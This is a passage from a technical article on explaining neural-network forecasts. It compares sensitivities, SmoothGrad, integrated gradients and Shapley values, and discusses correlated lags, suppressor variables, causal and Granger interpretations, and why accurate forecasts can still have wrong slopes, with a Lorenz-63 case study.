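Computing exact Shapley values for a network with p inputs takes 2^p forecasts per baseline, which is four for the two-lag network but about 69 billion for one with 36 inputs. Sampling 100 random orders of the inputs would reduce this to about 3,600 forecasts but add some sampling error. Another solution is to treat all the lags of a variable as one input, which García-García and colleagues call Vector SHAP. If the 36 inputs are 12 lags of three variables, eight forecasts are enough. The result shows how much interest rates contributed, for example, but not whether last month's rate mattered more than last year's.

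### Erratic slopes

As an earlier section showed, a ReLU network's slope can jump between dates with almost identical data, and averaging it over nearby values of the input helps. *SmoothGrad* does this for all inputs at once by adding random noise ε to them n times:

(1/n) Σ ∂f/∂x_j (x + ε_i)

Averaging slopes over noisy copies of the input requires no baseline, but the analyst has to choose the size of the noise. At (0.8, 0.4), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the slope for x1 from 0.6 to 0.46, because about 16% of the noisy copies fall beyond the kink. Each copy requires a backward pass. With 50 copies, the average still has a standard error of about 0.05, so using too few copies can add noise instead of removing it.

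### Different questions, different answers

Applied to the same forecast of 0.60 at (1.4, 0.4), these methods give very different numbers.

| Method | Reference input | x1 | x2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | None | −0.30 | 0.30 | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | None | −0.28 | 0.30 | One backward pass per copy |
| Finite change in x1 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | Not changed | Two forecasts |
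| Input times gradient | (0, 0) | −0.42 | 0.12 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.12 | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.12 | Four forecasts |

All of these numbers are correct. The first two rows are rates, in units of forecast per unit of input, and the others are amounts of forecast. Someone who expects a small upward revision to x1 needs the sensitivity, which shows that the forecast would fall. Someone who wants to know why the forecast is 0.60 instead of zero needs an attribution, which shows that most of the forecast comes from x1.

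Problems arise when people use attributions in place of partial derivatives, or the reverse. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give 0.48 to x1 and 0.12 to x2 at (0.8, 0.4), the same as at the previous point. But a small rise in x1 raises the forecast at the previous point and lowers it at (0.8, 0.4).

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their results cover methods that are complete and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. For classes of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. An attribution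 of zero also does not mean that the output is insensitive to the input.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions may work better on networks trained in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on eight standard datasets. They consider the gradient reliable for very small changes. For larger ones, they recommend running the model many times with different inputs, as an analyst would to draw a response curve.

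### Derivatives and Shapley values in a value-at-risk model

Finance provides a direct comparison of the two approaches. Chronopoulos, Raftapostolos and Kapetanios (2023), in *Forecasting Value-at-Risk using deep neural network quantile regression*, trained ReLU networks to forecast *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability. They used 9,053 daily observations of the S&P 500, a US share index, from September 1985 to August 2020, and probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. They tried four sets of inputs:

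- volatility estimated with a GARCH model, in which large returns raise the estimate for later days
- volatility estimated as a weighted average of past squared returns
- the previous value-at-risk and the absolute size of the last return
- the previous value-at-risk, with positive and negative returns as separate inputs

They tested the forecasts on the last 2,000 days, which they had held back, and found that the networks' errors were 50% to 98% smaller than those of a linear model. They used the whole sample to explain the forecasts, plotting each input's partial derivative over time next to its SHAP value and the linear model's constant coefficient. They say they obtained the SHAP values through DeepLIFT, an approximation that compares each unit's activation with its value at a baseline and passes the differences back through the network.

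Partial derivatives and SHAP values identified the same inputs as important. In the model with three inputs, the previous value-at-risk mattered most, negative returns had some influence and positive returns had almost none. The derivatives stayed close to the linear coefficient most of the time but rose during crises. The largest increase was in 1987, the year of the Black Monday crash, and others came in 2008 and March 2020. The SHAP values followed a similar pattern but varied much more. The study concludes that derivatives are more stable, easier to interpret and much faster to compute.

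The claim about stability is weaker than it seems, because two of the four models have only one input. By completeness, the Shapley value of a single input is the forecast minus the baseline forecast. In those two models, the SHAP line is therefore the value-at-risk forecast shifted up or down, and it is volatile because market risk is volatile.

The same problem affects models with several inputs. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous value-at-risk, which rises from 2% on a normal day to 10% in a crisis. The derivative is 0.9 on both days. With the normal day as the baseline, the Shapley value rises from 0 to 7.2 percentage points. The model contains no noise, so this rise comes entirely from the change in the input.

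Near a kink, derivatives can be less stable than Shapley values. When x1 moves from 0.99 to 1.01 in the two-lag network, the derivative with respect to x1 changes sign, but the Shapley value of x1, with a baseline of zero, only rises from 0.594 to 0.597. A fair test of noise would retrain the network with different random seeds and compare how much each measure varies across seeds on the same date, relative to how much it moves over time. Chronopoulos and colleagues instead compare the plotted lines, which mix noise with real changes in the market.

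Derivatives are faster to compute than Shapley values, but the difference matters little for networks this small. With three inputs and one baseline, exact Shapley values take eight forecasts per day, or about 72,000 for the whole sample, which a modern computer can produce in seconds. Speed would matter much more with dozens of lags. The derivatives' most useful feature in this study is their natural benchmark. If the relationship were linear, they would equal a constant coefficient, so their rise in 1987 and 2008 shows that the networks had learned a stronger response in crises.

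### Benchmarks on time series

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of these methods on time series. It compared ten methods on four types of network and 70 synthetic datasets. The methods included plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and several versions of Shapley values. Most examples had 50 variables over 50 time steps. The researchers added a constant to certain cells of this grid for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew which cells contained information.

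The networks classified more than 95% of examples correctly, but the methods often failed to find the informative cells. They tended to identify the right time steps but highlight nearly every variable within them. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, a recurrent network, removing the cells that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as removing random cells.

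Ismail and colleagues proposed a correction that scores time steps and variables separately. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole map of scores changes, repeats this for each variable within the important time steps, and multiplies the two results. The correction improved the maps substantially, but a 50-by-50 input could require computing 2,550 extra maps.

The benchmark has two limits for forecasters. It tested classification, and it scored methods on finding informative cells, which the network may not use. If twenty cells carry the same signal, a network can classify perfectly using five of them, and a method that correctly identified those five would be penalized for missing the rest. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. *TempShap* (2026) nevertheless cites their finding as a reason to distrust saliency over time. It proposes Shapley values,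 based on forecast error, for each combination of past value and horizon. These measure how much a past value improves accuracy, not how far it moves the forecast.

Integrated gradients has done better in recent classification tests, though not uniformly. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to predict deaths, lengths of stay and a complication of diabetes. They trained three networks for each task and checked whether removing the inputs that a method ranked highly changed the prediction more than removing the others. Integrated gradients and SHAP beat random rankings in all nine cases, and integrated gradients beat SHAP in seven. DeepLIFT did worse than random rankings in three cases, all involving networks with attention, so this result doesn't count against its use in the value-at-risk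 study. Explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions with SHAP would take an estimated 300 hours.

Integrated gradients scored 0.59, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect, for finding the time points that mattered in four synthetic datasets in *TimeSliver* (2026). Such scores depend heavily on how researchers construct the data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers a shared software package for generating such datasets, because each research group had been writing its own code.

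Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* that researchers have designed methods for verifying a model's behaviour almost exclusively for classification rather than forecasting. Their forecaster learns to use only 14–20% of the past observations, so it produces its explanation along with the forecast.

*NVExplain* (2026) tests explanations of forecasts by replacing the lags that each method ranks highest with the average of their series. It reports the percentage of horizons at which the forecast changes enough to pass the test.

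| Method | Electricity transformers | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values for sequences) | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| NVExplain (flow version) | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

Integrated gradients did far better than random on all four datasets, and better than NVExplain's own method on influenza. Attention weights, which some forecasters present as explanations, were no better than random on two of the datasets. The comparison leaves out plain sensitivities, but the test wouldn't suit them. If a lag is already at its average, replacing it with the average doesn't change the forecast, however sensitive the forecast is to that lag.

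Other researchers judge explanations by a different standard. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a series in which the newer value is always a fixed multiple δ of the older one. One model forecasts β times the newer value. A second model adds γ · (newer − δ · older) to that forecast. This term is zero for every input that can occur, so the two models make the same forecasts. Yet in the second model, plain gradients give the older value a score of 0.25, and integrated gradients and a version of SHAP both give it 0.20.

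The paper counts these scores as errors. They accurately describe the second model, because its forecast would change if the older value changed alone, although that can never happen in this series.

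## Correlated lags and causal claims

A partial derivative measures how the forecast responds when one past value changes and the other inputs stay fixed, but real series rarely change that way. If inflation was unusually high last month, it was probably high the month before, and wages and import prices were probably rising too. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the other inputs should stay fixed when one changes or move as they usually do.

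### Partial and total effects

In the two-lag network at (0.8, 0.4), the slope is 0.6 for x1 and 0.3 for x2. Suppose x2 has typically been 0.8 higher in past data for each unit that x1 was higher. If x1 rises slightly and x2 rises with it at that rate, the forecast rises by 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84 per unit of x1. At (1.2, 0.4), where the slope for x1 is −0.3, the same calculation gives −0.06.

Pesaran and Smith (2014), in *Signs of impact effects in time series regression models*, distinguish these two quantities. The ordinary regression coefficient is a *ceteris paribus* effect, meaning that other things stay equal. The *total impact effect* lets the other variables adjust as their past correlations suggest. For input i it is

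λ_i = Σ_j β_j γ_ji

Here β_j is the coefficient on input j, and γ_ji is the typical change in input j when input i rises by one unit (so γ_ii = 1). In a linear model, λ_i equals the coefficient from a regression of the outcome on input i alone. λ_i can have the opposite sign to β_i, so an unexpected sign on a coefficient doesn't prove the model is wrong. For a network, the sensitivities on the chosen date replace the β's.

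If a statistical office revises last month's figure but not the earlier one, x2, the forecast changes at a rate of 0.6, the partial derivative. Someone comparing months of high and low inflation needs 0.84 instead, because x2 also differs between those months.

However, 0.84 is not the effect of setting x1, because x2 came first and changing x1 cannot alter x2. The calculation makes more causal sense forwards in time. If raising x2 by one unit raises x1 by 0.8 a month later, the total effect of x2 on the forecast is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78, although the slope for x2 is only 0.3.

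Pesaran and Smith apply this reasoning to quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds. They assume it changes the gap between long and short interest rates, which affects growth both directly and through the exchange rate. Suppose a one-point fall in the gap raises growth by 0.2 directly and by 0.3 through the exchange rate. A network with both inputs would show a response of 0.2, but the policy would raise growth by 0.5. Pesaran and Smith therefore leave the exchange rate out when estimating the policy's effect. A forecaster would probably keep it, because it improves the forecast.

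Some inputs can't move alone even in principle. Pesaran and Smith's example is a regression that contains both a variable and its square. Forecasting networks often have a similar pair, such as last month's value and a twelve-month average that includes it. The analyst can avoid this problem by differentiating with respect to the raw series, which accounts for the resulting change in the average.

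### How training divides a shared slope

Strong correlation also makes the partial slopes hard to estimate. Suppose x2 were always exactly 0.8 times x1. These four formulas would then give identical forecasts on every date:

- 0.6·x1 + 0.3·x2
- 0.84·x1
- 1.05·x2
- 1.2·x1 − 0.45·x2

No amount of such data could distinguish between the formulas, so the choice depends on how the analyst trains the model. A very small penalty on the squared coefficients would produce slopes of about 0.51 and 0.41. A very small penalty on their absolute values would produce 0.84 and 0. With no penalty, the slopes depend on the starting weights. The total effect of x1 is 0.84 in every case, so the data determine that effect but not the partial slopes.

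Real lags are rarely exact multiples of each other, but high correlation is enough to make the problem serious. If two inputs in a linear regression have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated inputs. A flexible network can also divide the slope between the inputs differently in different parts of the data.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how much the ranking of inputs changes when a network is retrained. They trained 20 networks on breast-tumour data with 30 inputs and ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values. For 87% of the 435 pairs of inputs, the order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons between networks. Two of the inputs, a perimeter and an area with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places 40% of the time. Recomputing the SHAP values of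 a single network with different background samples made only 11% of pairs unstable, so approximation error explains little of the result. Some of the instability may come from the data, since each run used a different split into training and test sets. The study ranked SHAP values, but slopes can vary just as freely when inputs are correlated.

Caraker and colleagues prove that if inputs are interchangeable, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Averaging worked well on their simulated data, but with boosted trees on the tumour data, averaging 25 models only cut reversals in the ranking of perimeter and area from 45% to 30%.

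A stable average can also be wrong. In the example above, a penalty on squared coefficients would give 0.51 and 0.41 in every run, whatever the true slopes were. When lags are this closely related, reporting the combined response of the group is safer because the data can determine it.

### Input combinations that never occurred

Changing one correlated input without the others can also take the network outside its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compare this to asking a medical model about pregnant men. They simulated an outcome from a linear formula with ten inputs, two of which were strongly correlated, and trained networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 observations. They shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the errors grew.

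Five inputs, including the correlated pair, had the same true coefficient of 1, but the shuffling test ranked the pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear regression on the same data gave the right order. Hooker and Mentch attribute this to shuffling creating combinations, such as a high x1 with a low x2, for which the network had almost no training data and has to extrapolate. The networks' response curves for individual observations also strayed far from the true straight lines.

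A sensitivity is less exposed to this problem because the analyst computes it at an input that occurred. But it still describes a step away from the data, in a direction that training may have constrained very little. Finite changes and response curves are riskier. If x1 usually stays within 0.1 of its predicted value for a given x2, then raising x1 by 0.6 while holding x2 fixed would be a change six times that size.

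To check for this, the analyst can predict each input from the others and compare the proposed change with the typical prediction error. If the change is much larger, the other inputs should change too. Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing an input and retraining the model. This shows whether the input adds information that the others lack, but two near-duplicates can both look useless because each can replace the other.

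### Inputs that cancel noise

Even a perfectly estimated slope can be large for an input that has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose a retailer's sales last month, x1, were the sum of underlying demand s and a calendar effect d, which depends on how many weekends the month had. Next month's sales will be s plus unpredictable noise, and last month's calendar has no bearing on them. If the network also receives x2 = d, the best forecast is

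x1 − x2 = (s + d) − d = s

The slope for x2 is −1, although x2 is unrelated to next month's sales. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example for brain recordings, where one channel picks up a signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. An input like x2, which helps the forecast by removing noise from another input, is called a *suppressor variable*.

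The −1 is also the true slope. If two months had the same total sales but one had an extra weekend, underlying demand must have been lower in that month. But the slope does not mean that an extra weekend last month would have reduced sales next month. An extra weekend would also have raised x1, and the two changes cancel in the forecast, so the total effect of x2 is −1 + 1 = 0.

A suppressor can have a larger slope than the input that carries the information. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best linear classifier when x1 contains a signal plus noise and x2, the suppressor, contains only noise correlated with that in x1. The ratio of x2's weight to x1's is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation of the noise and s1 and s2 are its standard deviations in x1 and x2. If c = 0.8 and s1 is three times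 s2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as x1's and has the opposite sign.

One lag can serve as a reference level for another. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing activity before and after it. The earlier activity gets a large weight even though it contains no information about the stimulus. Similarly, a network that forecasts from the latest change in a series will have a negative slope for the older value, which may be only a reference level.

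Switching to an attribution method doesn't generally help. Wilming and colleagues show that integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and common versions of Shapley values also give suppressors nonzero scores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that a method should assign importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome. That standard is sensible for someone looking for new predictors or possible causes, but wrong for someone auditing the network, because an error in the retailer's calendar data would carry into the forecast.

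For linear models, the 2013 paper proposes replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. For the retailer's x2, this covariance is zero. The covariance equals Pesaran and Smith's total effect multiplied by the variance of the input, so the two fields have arrived at essentially the same correction. The correction removes suppressors but doesn't identify causes. For example, a barometer reading has a strong total association with later rain but doesn't cause it.

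### What a causal reading needs

A slope equals the effect of setting an input only if the network accounts for everything that moves both the input and the later outcome. Clarke and Polselli state this condition using *potential outcomes*, the outcomes that would follow from each level of a treatment. Among observations with the same controls and fixed characteristics, the treatment that actually occurred must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. The barometer fails this condition because air pressure moves both the needle and the weather.

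Policy variables usually fail for a subtler reason. Officials act on what they expect to happen, and they often know things that the network doesn't. Suppose a government receives an early warning, perhaps about a new variant, and that

strictness = 0.5 × warning + other reasons

infections two weeks later = warning − 0.4 × strictness + chance

Suppose each extra unit of strictness prevents 0.4 units of infections, the warning has a variance of 1, and the other reasons have an independent variance of 0.25. If the network doesn't receive the warning as an input, the true slope of expected infections with respect to strictness is −0.4 + 0.5/0.5 = 0.6. A perfectly trained network would correctly predict more infections after stricter policy, but a careless reader would conclude that the policy backfired.

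The strictness variable in this example is already lagged by two weeks. Lagging a policy variable, as Chronopoulos and colleagues did in their pandemic study, ensures that the policy came before the outcome, but officials may already have had information about the outcome when they set the policy. A longer lag may help if officials can't predict that far ahead. But policies tend to last, so strictness six weeks ago also predicts strictness last week, and the slope for the earlier strictness may partly reflect the later policy.

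A better solution is to give the network the information that officials had, such as hospital reports and their own forecasts. But if those inputs predicted strictness perfectly, no two dates would have the same inputs and different policies, and training could divide the slopes arbitrarily between the policy and the other inputs. The same would happen if the analyst added air pressure to a network that already had readings from an accurate barometer. A causal estimate needs some variation in policy that is unrelated to expected infections, such as a court striking down a rule. That variation must also be large enough to cover the change under discussion, since the effects of small adjustments to opening hours are little guide to the effects of a lockdown.

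A single forecasting network usually can't give the total causal effect of every lag of a policy, even if it has all the relevant data. For example, infections two weeks ago reflect the policy of four weeks ago, and they also influenced the policy of last week. Including them as an input hides part of the older policy's effect, as the exchange rate did with quantitative easing. If they are left out, the slope for the newer policy also reflects the reasons for that policy.

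### Granger causality from gradients

Economists have a much weaker notion of causality that suits forecasting models better. One series *Granger-causes* another if its past values improve predictions of the other series beyond what the rest of the available past data provide. Granger causality is about usefulness for prediction, so barometer readings can Granger-cause rain even though they don't make it rain. *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series* therefore distinguishes Granger causality from causal effects defined by what would happen under different treatments.

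In *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) infer Granger causality from a network's gradients. They train one feed-forward ReLU network to forecast all the series together. For each pair of series, they average the absolute gradients of one series' forecasts with respect to the other's past values. Training minimises the forecast error plus a penalty on these averages, which pushes the gradients for unhelpful inputs towards zero.

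The remaining slopes are rarely exactly zero, so Liu and colleagues compare them with slopes learned from scrambled data. They break each series into waves of different frequencies, shift the waves by random amounts and add them back together. This preserves the strength of each wave but destroys the series' timing relative to one another. They retrain the network on many such datasets and count how often the scrambled data produce a slope as large as the real one. They then adjust the resulting p-values for the number of pairs tested, aiming for a false discovery rate of 5%.

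The method was nearly perfect on the Lorenz-96 equations, a simulated system with 40 variables, all of which the network could see. On simulated gene networks with 100 genes and 210 time points, it ranked a real link above a false one 63% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its results on three industrial processes varied widely:

| Process | Variables | Reported links that were real | Real links found | F1 score | Best rival's F1 |
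|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman chemical plant | 31 | 35% | 29% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Food factory | 17 | 40% | 71% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Debutanizer (a distillation column) | 8 | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, and a perfect score is 1. On every process, Liu and colleagues' method had the highest F1 of the eight they compared. But about two-thirds of the links it reported in the chemical plant were false, and it missed most of the real ones. In the food factory, three other methods made fewer errors in total because they reported far fewer links.

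The significance test can't fix this, because scrambling destroys every relationship between the series at once. Two series that share an unmeasured cause would still have a larger slope in the real data than in the scrambled data, so the link between them could easily pass. Separately, the penalty shrinks the slopes, and when two inputs are near-duplicates it may keep one and drop the other, as in the 0.84 and 0 example. The output is best treated as a list of candidate links for engineers to investigate, and the slopes shouldn't be used to predict the effect of turning a valve.

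### Estimating an effect instead of reading a slope

The debiased estimators described earlier also produce average derivatives, but an analyst who wants a causal effect chooses inputs differently from a forecaster, who includes whatever predicts well. The analyst first chooses one treatment, then controls for variables that could have influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and leaves out variables that the treatment affects.

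Clarke and Polselli also point out that machine-learning methods are trained to minimise prediction error, which doesn't necessarily minimise bias in an estimated effect. For example, a forecaster can safely drop a control that barely improves the forecast, but if that control strongly predicts the treatment, dropping it can badly distort the treatment's slope. Debiased estimators guard against this by modelling the treatment too. Clarke and Polselli also cite Klosin and Vilgalys's estimator for average derivatives in panels, which uses changes from one period to the next to remove fixed differences between people or countries.

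These methods still need the right controls. In the policy example, a debiased estimator that omitted the early warning would converge to 0.6 as the sample grew, and its standard error would keep shrinking.

A neural network can also help estimate a causal effect without being differentiated. In *Covariate-Adjusted Deep Causal Learning for Heterogeneous Panel Data Models*, Zhou, Han and Yu (2025) consider policies that different places adopt at different times and never reverse. They train ReLU networks only on observations without the policy, then use them to predict the outcomes that adopting places would have had without it. The estimated effect is the average difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The method needs at least one place that never adopts the policy, and it assumes that a policy in one place doesn't affect outcomes elsewhere. Both conditions would be hard to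 meet in a pandemic, when nearly every government may impose restrictions and infections cross borders.

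## Why an accurate forecast can have the wrong slope

Even the true slope may not be a causal effect, as the previous section showed. A more basic problem is that a trained network may not have the true slope, however accurate its forecasts are, because training only penalizes errors in the forecast values.

### A small ripple with a steep slope

Suppose the real relationship is f(x) and a network has learned

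f(x) + e·sin(x/e²)

The extra term, e·sin(x/e²), always lies between −e and e, so the network's forecasts are wrong by at most e. The slope of that term is (1/e)·cos(x/e²), so the network's slope can be wrong by as much as 1/e. With e = 0.01, the forecasts are off by at most 0.01, but the slope can be off by 100. Reducing e to 0.001 makes the forecasts ten times as accurate but raises the largest slope error to 1,000.

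Testing on new data would barely reveal the ripple. With e = 0.01, it adds 0.00005 to the average squared error. If the outcome contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect forecast has an average squared error of 0.01, so the ripple raises that error by only 0.5%.

*Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* (Wu and Li, 2024) gives a more general version, n^(−k)·sin(nx) with k between 0 and 1. As n grows, the values shrink towards zero and the slopes get steeper. Setting k = ½ and n = 1/e² gives the formula above.

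Finite changes are much safer. If two forecasts are each within 0.01 of the truth, the difference between them is within 0.02 of the true difference, whatever the slopes are. If the input changes by 0.5, the average slope is therefore wrong by at most 0.04. This is another reason to prefer realistic changes to tiny ones, as long as the network is accurate at both endpoints.

A limit on curvature would also rule out the ripple. Suppose the slope error at some point is s, and it can change by at most M per unit of x. It then needs a distance of at least s/M on each side to fall to zero. Over that stretch, the error in the values changes by at least s²/M. But that error always lies between −e and e, so it can't change by more than 2e. It follows that

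s ≤ √(2eM)

With e = 0.01 and M = 1, the slope error is at most 0.14. For the ripple, M is a million, so the limit is 141. Because of the square root, making the forecasts 100 times as accurate reduces the limit on the slope error only tenfold.

### What training guarantees

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that a network with one hidden layer of suitably smooth units can approximate both a smooth function and its derivatives as closely as desired. The approximation theorems in the first section cover only values. However, the 1990 result shows only that such a network exists. Gallant and White showed in 1992 that fitting a network by least squares can also recover the derivatives, if the number of hidden units grows with the sample size and the roughness of the candidate functions is limited. This limit serves the same purpose as M, but ordinary training doesn't impose one explicitly.

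Fan and colleagues, whose smoothing method appeared earlier, show how easily a deep ReLU network can be rough. Three ReLU units are enough to make a triangle:

2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − ½) + 2·ReLU(t − 1)

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result through three more units of the same kind gives two triangles, each twice as steep, and every further layer doubles the number of triangles. If the final output is scaled to keep the slopes at 2 and −2, each added layer halves the triangles' height. Ten layers, with 30 units in total, produce 512 triangles about 0.002 high. A network could add this sawtooth to a perfect forecast and lose almost no accuracy, but the forecast's slope would be wrong by 2 almost everywhere.

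Training would probably rarely produce anything so regular. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that other networks get both the values and the slopes right. In their example the target is zero everywhere, so a network that always outputs zero would match it perfectly. But they argue that with noisy data, nothing guarantees that training will produce that network. They add that the problem isn't specific to ReLU, because it comes from the way deep networks can oscillate.

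Wu and Li prove error bounds for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and whose weights are limited in total size. Together these two conditions limit the curvature. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the average squared forecast error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for n observations, and the bound on the average squared slope error in proportion to n^(−1/4). Halving the forecast bound therefore takes four times as much data, and halving the slope bound takes 16 times as much. The proof uses integration by parts to limit the squared slope error to roughly the curvature times the forecast error, the same trade-off as in the formula above.

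The assumptions are demanding. The observations must be independent, training must find the best possible fit, and the real relationship must itself be a network of the chosen kind. Both the true function and the trained network must also level off in the outward direction at the edges of the data. Even a sloping straight line fails this last condition. The bound can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

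Wu and Li conclude that ReLU is unsuitable for estimating derivatives. Their proof assumes a bounded second derivative, which ReLU lacks, but that shows only that the proof doesn't cover ReLU. Fan and colleagues obtain a guarantee for ReLU networks by smoothing the derivatives after training.

In a small simulation, Wu and Li generated data from random neural networks with 100 inputs, only five of which mattered, and trained networks of two and three layers on 50 to 100 observations. Slope errors exceeded forecast errors by much less with softplus than with ReLU, which gives softplus some practical support. But the function being estimated was itself a small neural network, which is about as favourable a case as possible.

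### The Lorenz-63 experiment

These results show what could go wrong or right in principle. To see how far a real network's slopes are from the truth, researchers need a system whose true slopes they can calculate. Higgs and colleagues used the model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, a drastic simplification of the motion of a fluid heated from below. It has three variables:

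dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system never settles or repeats. Its state circles one of two lobes, arranged like a butterfly's wings, and sometimes crosses to the other. Two nearby states on the same lobe usually stay close for a while. Between the lobes, where x and y are near zero, a small difference in x or y can send two states to opposite lobes, but a difference in z has little effect.

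The researchers simulated 200,000 steps of 0.01 time units and trained a network to predict x, y and z 25 steps ahead from their current values in a single pass. The network had three hidden layers of ReLU units. The researchers trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped after ten passes through the data without improvement. They used the first 64% of the simulation for training, the next 16% for deciding when to stop and the last 20% for testing. On the test data, R² was 0.9999.

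They calculated the reference derivatives from the equations, without using the network. At any state, the derivatives of the three rates of change are:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| dy/dt | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| dz/dt | y | x | −8/3 |

Multiplying this table by a small change in the state, and then by 0.01, gives roughly how much the change grows over one short step. Applying the chain rule over 25 steps gives the nine derivatives of the later variables with respect to the starting variables. This is the tangent linear calculation described earlier, with the governing equations in place of the network.

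#### Three families of methods, four measures

Higgs and colleagues tested seven explanation methods. Sensitivities and attributions are different quantities, so a single reference would have been unfair. They therefore built a separate reference for each family of methods by putting the true derivatives into that family's formula.

| Family | Methods | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plain gradient | True derivative |
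| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input times gradient; three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation | True derivative times the current state |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients; exact Shapley values | True derivative averaged along a path from the baseline, times the distance |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the forecast and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed, until it reaches the inputs.

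The researchers compared each method with each reference at 500 states, using four measures:

- *Sign agreement* is the share of values with the correct sign, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values.
- *Dominant-variable accuracy* is how often the method identifies the input with the largest effect on each output. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
- *Rank correlation* measures whether the method puts the three inputs in the right order at each state.
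- *Magnitude correlation* measures whether the method's values are large where the reference values are large, across all states.

Each family scored highest against its own reference. For the two attribution families, sign agreement was 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 with the other family's. The gap was much wider for magnitude correlation, which was 0.86 to 0.99 for matching pairs, except for one version of relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions, and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched pairs. An analyst who checked only the signs could easily conclude that a method was measuring the right quantity when it wasn't.

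The choice of baseline can make explanations from different families of methods look similar. When the researchers used real states close to the one they were explaining as the baseline, instead of the average state, the pattern of Shapley values resembled that of the sensitivities. Both then described how the forecast responds to small, realistic departures from the current state.

#### Worse slopes where the forecasts were better

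These scores are averages over the whole system and hide large differences between regions. To find these differences, Higgs and colleagues treated the nine network values at each state as one vector and the nine reference values as another. They measured the error as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is zero when the vectors are proportional. They then related this error to how unevenly the equations stretch small changes at that state, measured as the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest. This ratio is high in the unstable corridor.

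For six of the seven methods, the error against the matching reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. But the network's forecast errors tended to rise with the ratio, so the slopes were often least accurate on the stable lobes, where the forecasts were best.

A network can keep a wrong slope after training if that slope adds little to its forecast error. Suppose two training states in the corridor differ by 0.1 in one variable, and the true slope is 3. Their outcomes differ by 0.3, so a network with a slope of zero would miss them by at least 0.15 on average, and training would correct the slope. On a lobe, the true slope might be 0.1, and the outcomes would differ by only 0.01. A network with a slope of −0.1 would have the wrong sign but might miss each outcome by only 0.01. Many wrong slopes give almost perfect forecasts there, so training does little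 to correct them.

The summary "worst where it forecasts best" overstates the evidence for this pattern. The correlation between forecast error and the stretching ratio was only 0.23, so many states on the lobes had poor forecasts and many in the corridor had good ones. Forecast error and slope error were each correlated with the stretching ratio, but that doesn't establish how closely the two errors are related.

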